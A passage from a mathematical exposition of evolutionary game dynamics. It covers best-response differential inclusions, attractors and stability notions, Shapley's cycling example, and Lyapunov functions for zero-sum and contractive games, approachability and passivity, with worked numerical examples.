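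A solution is an absolutely continuous path whose velocity $\dot x(t)$ lies in $F(x(t))$ at almost every time $t$. "Almost every" allows the path to have corners where the best reply changes and the path turns towards a new target. Absolute continuity means that the path's change in position is the integral of its velocity, which excludes paths that move even though their velocity is zero at almost every time. Under the three assumptions, at least one solution passes through each point.

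The same device covers any rule under which behaviour jumps. Where the velocity is discontinuous, $F(x)$ also includes all the limits of nearby velocities and all their averages. *From Discrete to Continuous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* (Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2026) does this for a population in which some people adopt a strategy once its share passes a threshold, others drop it once its share passes a threshold, and others copy the highest earners. In a finite population the shares can fluctuate for ever, but every solution of the inclusion converges to an equilibrium, in some cases one of a continuum, and the fluctuations vanish as the population grows. *Multi-type random game dynamics* (Vyas, Das and colleagues, 2026) models people who arrive one at a time and choose once, as in a concert queue with several price levels. With two options the shares always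 converge to a point, but with three or more they can cycle.

### Many paths from one state

Existence comes without uniqueness. Take the coordination game with payoffs 2 and 1 on the diagonal, now with a single population, and let $x$ be the share that plays the first action. The two actions tie at $x=\tfrac13$, so

$$\dot x\in\begin{cases}\{-x\} & x<\tfrac13\\[2pt] \left[-\tfrac13,\tfrac23\right] & x=\tfrac13\\[2pt] \{1-x\} & x>\tfrac13\end{cases}$$

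Exactly one path starts from each state other than $\tfrac13$, and it goes to 0 or to 1. Infinitely many paths start from $\tfrac13$. The population may stay there forever, because the inclusion allows velocity 0 there. It may also wait for any length of time $\tau$ and then follow $x(t)=1-\tfrac23e^{-(t-\tau)}$ upwards or $x(t)=\tfrac13e^{-(t-\tau)}$ downwards. One unit of time after the population leaves $\tfrac13$, the share is 0.75 on the upward path and 0.12 on the downward path.

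Under the replicator dynamic, no path can leave a rest point in finite time, because the speed near a rest point shrinks in proportion to the distance from it. A population that starts at 0.334 takes about 7.3 units of time to reach 0.433. Under the best-response dynamic it takes 0.16, because the speed is close to $\tfrac23$ right next to the equilibrium.

As Sandholm recalls, the solutions from one state still form a compact and connected set over any bounded period. In this example, the later a solution starts to rise or fall, the closer it is to the one that never moves, so the motionless solution connects the rising solutions to the falling ones.

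With three strategies the possibilities multiply. In a game due to the mathematician Christopher Zeeman, with payoff matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&6&-4\\ -3&0&5\\ -1&3&0\end{pmatrix},$$

the uniform mixture is an equilibrium. Sandholm shows that a population there may stay, may head for the strict equilibrium at the first strategy, or may move off towards a second mixed equilibrium. On the way it may turn aside towards the third strategy and come back to the uniform mixture, where the same choices arise again. So some solutions rest at this equilibrium while others leave it and return for ever.

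### Staying inside a set

Because there may be many solutions from a state $x$, Benaïm and colleagues work with the set $\Phi_t(x)$ of all states that these solutions can reach at time $t$. The limit set of a path is the set of states that it comes arbitrarily close to at arbitrarily late times. If the path converges, this is one point, and if it winds onto a cycle, it is the whole cycle.

A set $A$ is invariant if at least one solution through each of its points stays in $A$ for all time, forwards and backwards. It is strongly positively invariant if no solution that starts in $A$ ever leaves it, that is, $\Phi_t(A)\subset A$ for all $t>0$. Neither property implies the other, even for motion on a line.

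In one example on the real line, the velocity is $-\operatorname{sgn}(x)$ with the jump filled in, so it is $-1$ to the right of 0, $+1$ to the left, and can take any value in $[-1,1]$ at 0. Every solution reaches 0 and stays there, because the velocity on either side points toward 0. The set $\{0\}$ is invariant and strongly positively invariant. However, a solution's past is not determined by its present, since a solution now at 0 may have been anywhere between $-s$ and $s$ at a time $s$ ago. The set $\{0\}$ therefore fails a stricter notion of invariance that also forbids solutions from entering the set. The interval $[-1,1]$ is strongly positively invariant but not invariant, because a solution now at $\tfrac12$ must have been outside the interval more than half a unit of time ago.

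In the other motion, the velocity is $x$ to the left of 0, $1$ to the right, and any value in $[0,1]$ at 0. A path at 0 may stay there forever, so $\{0\}$ is invariant. It may also leave to the right at any moment, so $\{0\}$ is not strongly positively invariant. The mixed equilibrium of the coordination game is also invariant but not strongly positively invariant, while the equilibrium of the Hawk–Dove game is like 0 in the motion $-\operatorname{sgn}(x)$.

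The entry game is an example with a continuum of equilibria, the segment without entry. Incumbents are indifferent there, so the fight probability $y$ may stay constant or move in either direction. If it falls to $\tfrac12$, entrants become indifferent and may begin to enter. Solutions can therefore leave the segment, which is invariant but not strongly positively invariant. The segment also attracts no points outside it. Once there is any entry, $\dot y=-y$, and $y$ drops below $\tfrac12$ within time $\ln 2\approx0.69$, before entry has died out. Play then goes to the equilibrium with entry. Under the replicator dynamic, by contrast, the segment attracted 11% of the square.

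The definition of invariance requires only that some solution through each state of the set stays in it, because invariance describes where play can be in the long run. The limit set of a bounded path is always invariant in this sense, but other solutions through the same states may leave it. In the coordination game, for example, the path that rests at $\tfrac13$ has the limit set $\{\tfrac13\}$, although other paths leave that state.

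### Stable, attracting and attractive sets

The remaining definitions describe how all solutions starting near a set behave. A set $A$ is Lyapunov stable if for every neighbourhood $U$ of $A$ there is a neighbourhood $V$ of $A$ such that no solution starting in $V$ leaves $U$. A compact set $A$ is attracting if it has a neighbourhood $U$ such that for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is a single time $t_\varepsilon$ after which all solutions starting in $U$ are within $\varepsilon$ of $A$. An attractor is an invariant attracting set.

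A set is attractive if the states reachable from each nearby starting point eventually close in on it. For an attracting set, a single deadline $t_\varepsilon$ must also apply to all these starting points. Terminology varies, and Sandholm (2013), in *Technical supplement to “Population Games and Deterministic Evolutionary Dynamics”*, uses "attracting" for the property without the common deadline.

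The point that moves round a circle with speed $\dot\theta=1-\cos\theta$ shows why it matters whether nearby paths must converge by a common deadline. A path that starts at a small angle $\theta_0>0$ takes $\cot(\theta_0/2)$ units of time to reach the side opposite the rest point, which is about 20 units for $\theta_0=0.1$ and 200 for $\theta_0=0.01$. However late the deadline, some path that started close to the rest point is on the far side of the circle at that time. The rest point is therefore neither Lyapunov stable nor attracting, although it is attractive. If we add a second coordinate that takes values in an interval and stays constant along each path, the rest point becomes a segment of rest points with the same properties.

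A set can also fail to be Lyapunov stable even when all nearby paths approach it by a common deadline. Under the velocity $-\operatorname{sgn}(x)$, every compact set that contains 0 is attracting, because all nearby paths reach 0 in bounded time. This includes $\{0,1\}$, but a path that starts at 1 leaves any small neighbourhood of that set on its way to 0. The table collects these cases.

| Motion | Set | Invariant | Strongly positively invariant | Lyapunov stable | Attractive | Attracting |
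|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\operatorname{sgn}(x)$ | $\{0\}$ | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| $-\operatorname{sgn}(x)$ | $[-1,1]$ | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| $-\operatorname{sgn}(x)$ | $\{0,1\}$ | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| $x$ left of 0, $1$ right of 0 | $\{0\}$ | yes | no | no | no | no |
| $1-\cos\theta$ on a circle | $\{0\}$ | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

Only the set in the top row is an attractor. An attracting set can contain points that aren't needed for attraction, and requiring invariance removes them. The attractor is the smallest of the attracting sets that uniformly attract a given neighbourhood.

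### The attractor theorem

Benaïm and colleagues call a set asymptotically stable if it is invariant, Lyapunov stable and attractive. They prove that a compact set is an attractor if and only if it is asymptotically stable. So if a compact invariant set is attractive and Lyapunov stable, then for each distance there is a uniform deadline by which all solutions starting in some fixed neighborhood stay within that distance of the set. Conversely, a compact invariant set with such deadlines is Lyapunov stable.

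Suppose first that a compact set $A$ is asymptotically stable. Choose a compact neighbourhood $B$ of $A$ from which all solutions approach $A$, and let $W$ be any neighbourhood of $A$. By Lyapunov stability, there is an open neighbourhood $V$ of $A$ such that solutions starting in $V$ remain in $W$. Every solution from $B$ enters $V$ at some time. If there were no common bound on these times, then for every $n$ some solution from $B$ would stay outside $V$ until time $n$. A subsequence of these solutions would converge, and by the closed graph its limit would be a solution from $B$ that never enters $V$, which is impossible. So there is a time $T$ after which all solutions from $B$ remain in $W$.

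Now suppose that $A$ is an attractor. To see that no solution can leave $A$, let $z$ be a state that some solution reaches from a point $x$ in $A$. By invariance, there are solutions that stay in $A$ for an arbitrarily long time and end at $x$. Continuing them from $x$ to $z$ gives solutions that start in $A$ and reach $z$ after an arbitrarily long time. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a deadline $T$ after which all solutions from the neighbourhood are within $\varepsilon$ of $A$. So $z$ is within every $\varepsilon$ of $A$, and since $A$ is closed, $z$ lies in $A$. Lyapunov stability follows, because solutions from the neighbourhood are close to $A$ after $T$, and those that start close enough to $A$ also stay close to it up to $T$, since solutions from $A$ itself stay in $A$ and nearby solutions cannot get far from it in a bounded time.

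Oyama (2014), in *Lecture Notes on Set-Valued Dynamical Systems*, gives a version for motions that run only forward in time, in which a compact set is attracting and strongly positively invariant if and only if it is attractive and Lyapunov stable. Oyama calls such a set asymptotically stable without requiring it to be invariant, so the interval $[-1,1]$ in the table is asymptotically stable under that definition.

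One can therefore prove that an attractor exists without locating it. If, at some time $T$, all solutions that started in a bounded open set $U$ or on its boundary are inside $U$, then $U$ contains an attractor that draws in all of $U$. Finding which states belong to the attractor usually takes a Lyapunov function.

### Every solution or some solution

Under the best-response dynamic, it matters whether every solution approaches a set or only some solution does. In the earlier game, strategies 1 and 2 always earn 1 and strategy 3 always earns 0, so every mixture of 1 and 2 is a best reply. Let $z$ be any point on the edge between 1 and 2. If the members who revise always divide in the proportions of $z$, the population converges to $z$ from any starting state. Therefore, if stability required only that some solution from each state converge, every point of the edge would be globally attracting.

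If attraction requires every solution that starts nearby to converge, no single point of the edge is an attractor, because the members who revise can divide between strategies 1 and 2 in different ways. But the share of strategy 3 obeys $\dot x_3=-x_3$ along every solution, so all solutions approach the edge, and the edge as a whole is an attractor.

In game theory, the condition generally needs to hold for every solution. The inclusion allows all motions consistent with players choosing best replies, and the theory does not specify how players break ties. A prediction that depended on convenient tie-breaking would assume something about behaviour that the model leaves open. When players learn step by step, small errors and accidents of timing decide the ties, and these are not chosen to make play converge. Requiring the condition for only some solution would suit a planner who controls the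 ties and might ask whether play can be steered to the set.

The condition on every solution can require each solution to approach the set separately, or all solutions from the same starting point to approach it uniformly. In the coordination game, each solution converges to one of the three equilibria 0, $\tfrac13$ and 1. But a population that starts at $\tfrac13$ can stay there for any length of time before leaving, so at any late time it could be almost anywhere between 0 and 1. The set of states reachable from $\tfrac13$ therefore does not approach $\{0,\tfrac13,1\}$, even though each solution does. Benaïm and colleagues show that the two requirements are equivalent for a Lyapunov stable compact set, so for such a set it is enough to check each solution separately. This result does not apply to $\{0,\tfrac13,1\}$, which is not Lyapunov stable.

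### An attractor without an equilibrium

None of these definitions mentions Nash equilibrium, and an attractor need not contain one. The classic example comes from a paper that Shapley published in 1964 to show that fictitious play can fail to converge. Each player has three strategies, and the row player's payoff comes first:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **2** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
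| **3** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The row player wants to match the column player, who wants to answer 1 with 3, 3 with 2, and 2 with 1. In the only equilibrium, both players mix uniformly. Their interests are partly opposed and partly shared, since both get nothing in three cells. Shapley thought that fictitious play fails only in games with elements of both competition and coordination.

Start when both players' best reply is 1. As the row player's state moves towards 1, the column player's gain from 3 grows, and at some point 3 becomes the column player's best reply. As the column player's state then moves towards 3, the row player follows. The best replies run through the pairs (1,1), (1,3), (3,3), (3,2), (2,2), (2,1) and back to (1,1). During each phase the state moves in a straight line, so a closed cycle of this kind is a hexagon, now known as the Shapley polygon. Solving for the path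 that returns exactly to its starting point gives these corners:

| Best replies in the phase | Row player's state at its start | Column player's state at its start |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.129, 0.594, 0.277 | 0.406, 0.406, 0.189 |
| (1,3) | 0.406, 0.406, 0.189 | 0.594, 0.277, 0.129 |
| (3,3) | 0.594, 0.277, 0.129 | 0.406, 0.189, 0.406 |
| (3,2) | 0.406, 0.189, 0.406 | 0.277, 0.129, 0.594 |
| (2,2) | 0.277, 0.129, 0.594 | 0.189, 0.406, 0.406 |
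| (2,1) | 0.189, 0.406, 0.406 | 0.129, 0.594, 0.277 |

Every phase lasts $\ln\theta\approx0.38$ units of time, where $\theta\approx1.466$ is the solution of $\theta^3-\theta^2=1$.

Play that starts near the equilibrium need not drift back to it. Let $S$ be the sum of the two players' best available payoffs, which is $\tfrac23$ at the equilibrium and larger at every other state. While the best replies are $(a,b)$, each player's best payoff moves towards the payoff in the cell $(a,b)$. In all six cells of the cycle the two payoffs add to 1, so $\dot S=1-S$. A path that starts near the equilibrium with best replies in one of these cells therefore moves away, and $S$ tends to 1, its value everywhere on the hexagon. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer (1995), in *Fictitious play, Shapley polygons, and the replicator equation*, prove that the polygon is the attractor of the best-response dynamic in this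 game. They also find such polygons in a three-player version of matching pennies and in Rock-Paper-Scissors. In Rock-Paper-Scissors the polygon arises when a loss lowers a player's payoff by more than a win raises it, and some solutions then start at the equilibrium and spiral out towards the polygon.

The equilibrium remains an invariant set, because a population that is exactly there may stay. But there is no reason to predict it, since paths that start arbitrarily close to it end up on the hexagon. Changing the payoffs slightly does not restore convergence, because Shapley proved that fictitious play fails to converge in a class of games whose payoffs have the same order, whatever their exact values.

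Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2007) recall that continuous-time fictitious play follows the same paths as the best-response dynamic, with time in the latter equal to the logarithm of time in the former. Phases of equal length in the best-response dynamic therefore become runs of play that are each 1.466 times as long as the one before, so each pair's next run is almost ten times as long as its last. Past frequencies never settle because every new run is long enough to move them again.

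A cycle of this kind still allows a prediction. Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer show that the time averages of the replicator dynamic approach the same polygons in all three games. Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2008), in *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, propose using the average state along the polygon to predict play in games whose mixed equilibria are unstable under learning. In Shapley's game that average is the uniform mixture, by symmetry, which is also the equilibrium, so an observer who recorded only the average could not distinguish the cycle from equilibrium play.

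## Lyapunov functions for sets and how they are built

Checking directly that a set is an attractor requires following every solution that starts near it. A Lyapunov function replaces this task with checking that a single number falls along every solution outside the set. The function is zero on the whole set and positive nearby, whereas earlier it was zero only at a single rest point.

### The theorem for sets

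Benaïm and colleagues start with a compact set $\Lambda$ and a bounded open neighbourhood $U$ of it that no solution leaves. Let $V$ be a continuous function on $U$ and its boundary that is zero exactly on $\Lambda$ and positive elsewhere. Suppose $V(y)<V(x)$ whenever a solution starts at a state $x$ in $U$ outside $\Lambda$ and later reaches $y$. Then $\Lambda$ is Lyapunov stable and attracting, and it contains an attractor whose basin contains $U$.

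The proof uses the sublevel sets $U_r=\{V<r\}$. As $r$ goes to zero, these sets shrink to $\Lambda$, because $V$ has a positive minimum outside any given neighbourhood of $\Lambda$. No solution leaves $U_r$, since $V$ falls along a solution while it is outside $\Lambda$, and a solution in $\Lambda$ stays there. If it left, $V$ would be positive at some later time and higher at every moment between the departure and that time. This is impossible because $V$ is continuous, so it must be close to zero just after the departure. Thus $\Lambda$ has arbitrarily small neighbourhoods that no solution leaves, which makes it Lyapunov stable.

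A solution that starts on the boundary of $U_r$, where $V=r$, is inside $U_r$ at every later time. By the criterion from the previous section, $U_r$ therefore contains an attractor $A$. Let $x$ be a state of $A$ where $V$ is largest. Since $A$ is invariant, some solution inside $A$ reaches $x$ from an earlier state. If $V(x)$ were positive, $V$ would have been higher at that earlier state, which contradicts the choice of $x$. So $V$ is zero on $A$, and $A$ lies in $\Lambda$.

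The attractor can be smaller than $\Lambda$. Under the motion $-\operatorname{sgn}(x)$ on the line, $V(x)=\max(|x|-1,0)$ satisfies the conditions for $\Lambda=[-1,1]$, but the attractor is $\{0\}$. If $\Lambda$ consists of Nash equilibria and the dynamic allows play to stay at each of them, then $\Lambda$ is invariant and is itself the attractor. Because $V$ is zero throughout $\Lambda$, it gives no information about movement inside the set. In the earlier example with a stable edge, $V=x_3$ does not determine where on the edge play goes.

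### Measuring how far a state is from equilibrium

The formula $\sum_a x_a^*\ln(x_a^*/x_a)$ for the replicator dynamic contains the equilibrium $x^*$, so it is of little use if the equilibria are unknown. But the definition of equilibrium is known, and a function can measure by how much a state violates it. For a population game, let

$$G(x)=\max_a F_a(x)-\sum_b x_bF_b(x).$$

The function $G$ is the difference between the best available payoff and the average payoff. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every strategy in use has the highest payoff, that is, at the Nash equilibria. Anyone who knows the payoffs can compute $G$ at any state without solving the game.

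In every game, $G$ is zero exactly at the Nash equilibria, but it does not always decrease along solutions. In the one-population coordination game with payoffs 2 and 1 on the diagonal, $G=(1-x)(3x-1)$ when the share $x$ of the first action is above $\tfrac13$. Under the best-response dynamic, a population that starts at $x=0.4$ moves towards $x=1$, and $G$ rises from 0.12 to 0.33 at $x=\tfrac23$ before falling to zero. $G$ cannot decrease along every solution of this game, because the set of all three equilibria would then be Lyapunov stable, and it is not.

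### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the corresponding function adds up what the two players could gain by deviating. Let $A$ contain the row player's payoffs, and let $x$ and $y$ be the two mixed strategies. The row player could gain $\max_a(Ay)_a-x^{\top}Ay$, and the column player could gain $x^{\top}Ay-\min_b(x^{\top}A)_b$. The current payoff cancels in the sum:

$$V(x,y)=\max_a(Ay)_a-\min_b(x^{\top}A)_b.$$

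Under the best-response dynamic, $\dot x=\alpha-x$ and $\dot y=\beta-y$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are best replies to $y$ and $x$. To find $\dot V$, we need the derivative of a maximum, and the maximising action may change or tie with others. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, settle this point with a short lemma. Let $g^*(t)$ be the largest of several functions $g_a(t)$. If $g_a$ is the largest at time $t$, then $g^*(t)-g^*(s)\le g_a(t)-g_a(s)$ for every other time $s$. Dividing by $t-s$ and letting $s$ approach $t$ first from below and then from above gives inequalities in both directions. So at almost every time the maximum has the same derivative as each of the functions that attain it. We can therefore hold the best replies fixed while differentiating:

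$$\dot V=\alpha^{\top}A(\beta-y)-(\alpha-x)^{\top}A\beta=-\big(\alpha^{\top}Ay-x^{\top}A\beta\big)=-V.$$

Hence $V(t)=V(0)e^{-t}$ along every solution, no matter how the players break ties. The term $\alpha^{\top}A\beta$ cancels because one player's gain at the pair of best replies is the other's loss.

In matching pennies, the row player wins 1 if the two coins match and loses 1 otherwise. If the row and column players show heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$, then $V=|2p-1|+|2q-1|$. At $p=0.8$ and $q=0.6$, $V=0.6+0.2=0.8$. The row player's best reply is heads, so $\dot p=0.2$, and the column player's is tails, so $\dot q=-0.6$. The first term of $V$ grows at rate 0.4 and the second shrinks at rate 1.2, so $V$ falls at rate 0.8, which matches the formula. The rows below show the start of the path and the first four times a best reply changes.

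| Time | $p$ | $q$ | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.800 |
| 0.18 | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| 0.69 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.400 |
| 1.03 | 0.357 | 0.500 | 0.286 |
| 1.28 | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.222 |

Play spirals around the equilibrium in ever smaller and quicker turns. Each player's term rises during part of every turn, but the sum of the terms always falls.

The same function handles a continuum. Take the zero-sum game with rows T, M and B, where T always earns 1, M earns 2 against L and −2 against R, and B earns the reverse. Let $t$, $m$ and $b$ be the probabilities of the rows and $\ell$ the probability of L. Then

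$$V=\max\big(1,\,|4\ell-2|\big)-t+2|m-b|.$$

This can be zero only if $t=1$ and $\ell$ lies between $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$, so the zero set is the segment of equilibria described earlier, although we can write down $V$ without finding the segment first. If the row player uses only T and $\ell=0.9$, then $V=0.6$, which is what the row player could gain by switching to M. All solutions approach the segment exponentially fast because $V$ is at least a positive constant times the distance to it.

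### Contractive games

Zero-sum games are the borderline case of contractive games. If payoffs are differentiable and $DF(x)$ is the matrix of their derivatives, the contractive condition is the same as $z^{\top}DF(x)z\le0$ for every vector $z$ whose entries sum to zero, that is, for every possible direction of motion. For the best-response dynamic in such a game, write $\dot x=\alpha-x$, where $\alpha$ is a mixture of currently best strategies. Then $G=(\alpha-x)^{\top}F(x)$. By the lemma on maxima,

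$$\dot G=\alpha^{\top}DF(x)\dot x-x^{\top}DF(x)\dot x-\dot x^{\top}F(x)=\dot x^{\top}DF(x)\dot x-G\le -G.$$

The last step uses the contractive condition. So $G$ falls at least as fast as $e^{-t}$, and the whole convex set of equilibria is globally asymptotically stable. For example, take Rock-Paper-Scissors with a win of 3 and a loss of 2. At the state $(0.5,0.3,0.2)$, Paper earns 1.1 and the average payoff is 0.31, so $G=0.79$. $G$ falls at a rate of 1.18, which is the sum of $G$ itself and 0.39 from the contractive term.

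*From Nash and Brown to Maynard Smith* (Hofbauer, 2000) proved that a single evolutionarily stable equilibrium is stable under three dynamics, which correspond to Nash's three proofs that equilibria exist. An equilibrium is evolutionarily stable if it does better against any alternative best reply than that alternative does against itself. The three dynamics are the best-response dynamic, a smoothed version of it, and the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, in which members switch to each strategy that earns more than the average payoff at a rate equal to the excess. Hofbauer and Sandholm prove convergence in all contractive games and add the Smith dynamic, in which members compare their strategy with another and, if the other earns more, switch at a rate equal to the difference.

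Each dynamic has its own Lyapunov function. Here $\hat F_a$ is the payoff of strategy $a$ minus the average payoff, and $[\,\cdot\,]_+$ is the positive part of a number. In equal-stakes Rock-Paper-Scissors at the state $(0.5,0.3,0.2)$, the payoffs are $-0.1$, $0.3$ and $-0.2$, and their average is zero. The table gives each function's value at this state and its rate of change under the dynamic in the same row.

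| Dynamic | Function | Value | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | $\max_a\hat F_a$ | 0.300 | −0.300 |
| Brown–von Neumann–Nash | $\tfrac12\sum_a[\hat F_a]_+^2$ | 0.045 | −0.027 |
| Smith | $\tfrac12\sum_a\sum_b x_a[F_b-F_a]_+^2$ | 0.066 | −0.030 |
| Replicator | $\sum_a x_a^*\ln(x_a^*/x_a)$ | 0.070 | 0 |

The first three functions are zero exactly on the set of equilibria and can be computed without knowing that set. The replicator function depends on $x^*$, and here it stays constant because the paths are closed loops. Every function of the state returns to its starting value when the path returns to its starting point, so no function could keep falling along these paths. In the 3-and-2 version, the replicator function falls at a rate of 0.023 at this state.

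In potential games, a single argument covers every dynamic that moves towards higher payoffs, because the potential rises. Hofbauer and Sandholm construct a counterexample in equal-stakes Rock-Paper-Scissors, which shows that moving towards higher payoffs does not guarantee convergence in that game. Members of the population switch to strategies that beat the average, as in the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic, but they almost stop switching to a strategy when the strategy it beats has an excess payoff above a small threshold $\varepsilon$. The population still always moves at an acute angle to the vector of payoffs, but for $\varepsilon$ below one tenth, many starting points lead to a permanent cycle. This is possible because the vector of payoffs in this game is always at right angles to the line that leads to the equilibrium, so a motion at an acute angle to the vector can bring the population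 closer to the equilibrium or take it further away.

Integrability rules this out. It requires the rates at which members switch to the different strategies to be the partial derivatives of a single function of the excess payoffs. The rates then point inwards on average around any circle centred on the equilibrium. The function also supplies the Lyapunov function. The Brown–von Neumann–Nash rates $[\hat F_a]_+$ are the derivatives of $\tfrac12\sum_a[\hat F_a]_+^2$, and the best-response rule corresponds in the same way to the maximum excess payoff. In the counterexample, the rate of switching to Rock depends on the payoff of Scissors, and no such function exists.

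Integrability ensures convergence to the set of equilibria if the switching rates also favour strategies that earn more than the average. To prove Lyapunov stability when there are several equilibria, Hofbauer and Sandholm also assume that the rate of switching to a strategy depends only on that strategy's own excess payoff. This makes the Lyapunov function zero exactly on the set of equilibria. Zusai later found a universal formula for Lyapunov functions that covers a wide range of dynamics in contractive games, as *Evolutionary dynamics in heterogeneous populations* (2018) reports, so it may not be necessary to build a separate function for each dynamic.

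### Distance to a set

The most direct candidate for $V$ is the distance to the target set. This requires knowing the set, as a player does after choosing it. In the setting of David Blackwell's 1956 approachability theorem, a player repeatedly receives an outcome with several components, such as the payoffs of both players, and wants the average outcome to approach a chosen set $\Lambda$ whatever the opponent does.

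In continuous time, let $w$ be the average outcome so far. The player's rule gives a mixed action for each $w$, and $C(w)$ is the convex set of expected outcomes the opponent can produce against that action. The average follows the differential inclusion $\dot w\in C(w)-w$. This is an inclusion because the opponent's behaviour is unknown, and a guarantee must hold for every solution.

For $w$ outside $\Lambda$, let $y$ be a nearest point of $\Lambda$, and draw the hyperplane through $y$ at right angles to the line from $w$ to $y$. Blackwell's condition is that all of $C(w)$ lies on the far side of this hyperplane from $w$, or on it:

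$$(w-y)^{\top}(c-y)\le0\quad\text{for all }c\in C(w).$$

The distance from $w$ to $\Lambda$ changes no faster than its distance to the fixed point $y$, so with $d=\|w-y\|$,

$$\dot d\le\frac{(w-y)^{\top}(c-w)}{d}=\frac{(w-y)^{\top}(c-y)}{d}-d\le-d.$$

The distance therefore falls at least as fast as $e^{-t}$, and Benaïm and colleagues conclude that $\Lambda$ contains an attractor. The opponent can push the average along the hyperplane or further across it, but cannot push it back.

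No-regret learning is an application of Blackwell's condition. Let $r_a$ be the player's average regret for not having always played action $a$. The target is the set of regret vectors with no positive component. Under Hart and Mas-Colell's rule, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to the positive part of its regret. If the average regrets are $w=(0.3,0.1,-0.2)$, the player chooses the first action with probability $\tfrac34$ and the second with probability $\tfrac14$. The nearest point of the target is $y=(0,0,-0.2)$, so $w-y=(0.3,0.1,0)$. Suppose the actions now earn 1, 0 and 0. The player's expected payoff is $\tfrac34$, so the new regrets are $\tfrac14$, $-\tfrac34$ and $-\tfrac34$. Their inner product with $w-y$ is $0.075-0.075=0$, and it is zero for any other payoffs too. Blackwell's condition therefore holds with equality, and the distance to the target, here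 0.316, shrinks exactly like $e^{-t}$.

The Lyapunov functions for contractive games are also based on distance to a set. The function for the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic is half the squared distance from the vector of excess payoffs to the set of vectors without a positive component, and $G$ is the distance to that set measured by the largest coordinate difference.

A target set need not be related to the equilibria of the one-shot game. Benaïm and colleagues study a rule for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that goes back to Stephen Smale. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a defector against a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Under the rule, a player cooperates when their average payoff is above the opponent's, defects when it is more than $\delta$ below, and may do anything otherwise. A player who is ahead and cooperates earns no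 more than the opponent in that round (3 against 3, or 0 against 5). A player who is behind and defects earns no less (1 against 1, or 5 against 0). Blackwell's condition holds for the band of average payoffs in which the player trails by between 0 and $\delta$, so average payoffs approach the band whatever the opponent does.

If both players follow such rules, their averages become equal. If at least one player's probability of cooperating also varies continuously with the averages, both averages converge to 3. This is because that player cooperates with certainty when the averages are equal, and mutual cooperation is the only point of equal payoffs where the averages can then stay. Without continuity, the theorem does not determine which points on the line of equal payoffs the averages approach.

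Benaïm, Hofbauer and Sorin, in *Stochastic Approximations and Differential Inclusions, Part II*, replace the distance to the target with any smooth function $Q\ge0$ that is zero exactly on the target and satisfies $\dot Q\le-BQ$ for some constant $B>0$ along all solutions. For a convex target, the squared distance is such a function. If the target is not convex, the target point nearest to $w$ can jump as $w$ moves, and the theorem then needs a stronger separation condition.

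### Energy functions for games with memory

In the games considered so far, payoffs depend only on the current state. Often they also depend on the past, for example if traffic reports lag behind traffic, or if people act on forecasts. The state must then include this memory, and a candidate Lyapunov function that depends only on the population shares may rise for a while.

*Population Games, Stable Games, and Passivity* (Fox and Shamma, 2013) adapts a method from electrical engineering. A circuit without a power source is passive, meaning that its stored energy cannot grow by more than the energy supplied to it. If two such circuits form a closed loop, each can gain energy only from the other, so their total stored energy never rises. A learning rule and a game also form a loop, since the rule turns payoffs into strategies and the game turns strategies into payoffs. The product $\dot x^{\top}\dot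 p$ corresponds to the power supplied to the rule, where $p$ is the vector of payoffs that members see.

A rule is $\delta$-passive if it has a storage function $L(x,p)\ge0$ such that $\dot L\le\dot x^{\top}\dot p$ for every path of payoffs. For the best-response dynamic, the function $G$ from above, written as $\max_a p_a-x^{\top}p$, is a storage function. The same calculation as before gives $\dot G=\dot x^{\top}\dot p-G$. In a contractive game $\dot x^{\top}\dot p=\dot x^{\top}DF(x)\dot x\le0$, so $\dot G\le-G$ and $G$ falls whenever it is positive.

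The separation of rule and game makes it possible to replace the game with another payoff mechanism. If the mechanism has a storage function $M$ with $\dot M\le-\dot x^{\top}\dot p$, then $L+M$ never rises. Take two identical roads with delay equal to the share of drivers, and let $s$ be the share on the northern road. The true advantage of the northern road is $1-2s$, but drivers see a lagging report $D$ that obeys $\dot D=\lambda(1-2s-D)$. Here $\dot x^{\top}\dot p=\dot s\dot D$, and $M=\dot D^2/(4\lambda)$ gives

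$$\dot M=\tfrac12\dot D(-2\dot s-\dot D)=-\dot s\dot D-\tfrac12\dot D^2.$$

When drivers follow the best-response dynamic, the total energy $G+M$ then falls at the rate $G+\tfrac12\dot D^2$. The rate is zero only if the report is accurate and nobody wants to switch, which happens at $s=\tfrac12$.

Fox and Shamma show that the dynamics known to converge in contractive games are $\delta$-passive, and they prove stability for certain games with memory and for players who smooth past payoffs or extrapolate trends. They also consider contrarian players, who mark down the payoff of any strategy whose popularity has risen over a fixed period, and find that passive dynamics still converge. *Payoff Dynamics Model and Evolutionary Dynamics Model* (Park, Martins and Shamma, 2019) develops the method into a general framework for engineering problems with many agents. *Nash Equilibrium Learning In Large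 Populations With First Order Payoff Modifications* (Hankins, Certório and colleagues, 2025) combines two notions of passivity to prove convergence to a set of equilibria when payoffs include an anticipating term, an averaging term or an approximation of a delay.

This method needs a storage function for each learning rule, and the replicator dynamic is not $\delta$-passive. In *Learning in Large Populations With Anticipatory Payoffs*, Jeng and Martins (2026) avoid this problem by constructing a function that depends only on the payoff mechanism. In the simplest version of their model, members act on the payoffs $p=F(x)+k\big(F(x)-F(q)\big)$, where $q$ is a smoothed record of the state with $\dot q=\lambda(x-q)$. When a strategy's payoff is falling, members therefore act as if it were lower than it currently is.

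On the two roads, let $r$ be the smoothed share of the northern road. The function is

$$L=\left(s-\tfrac12\right)^2+k(s-r)^2.$$

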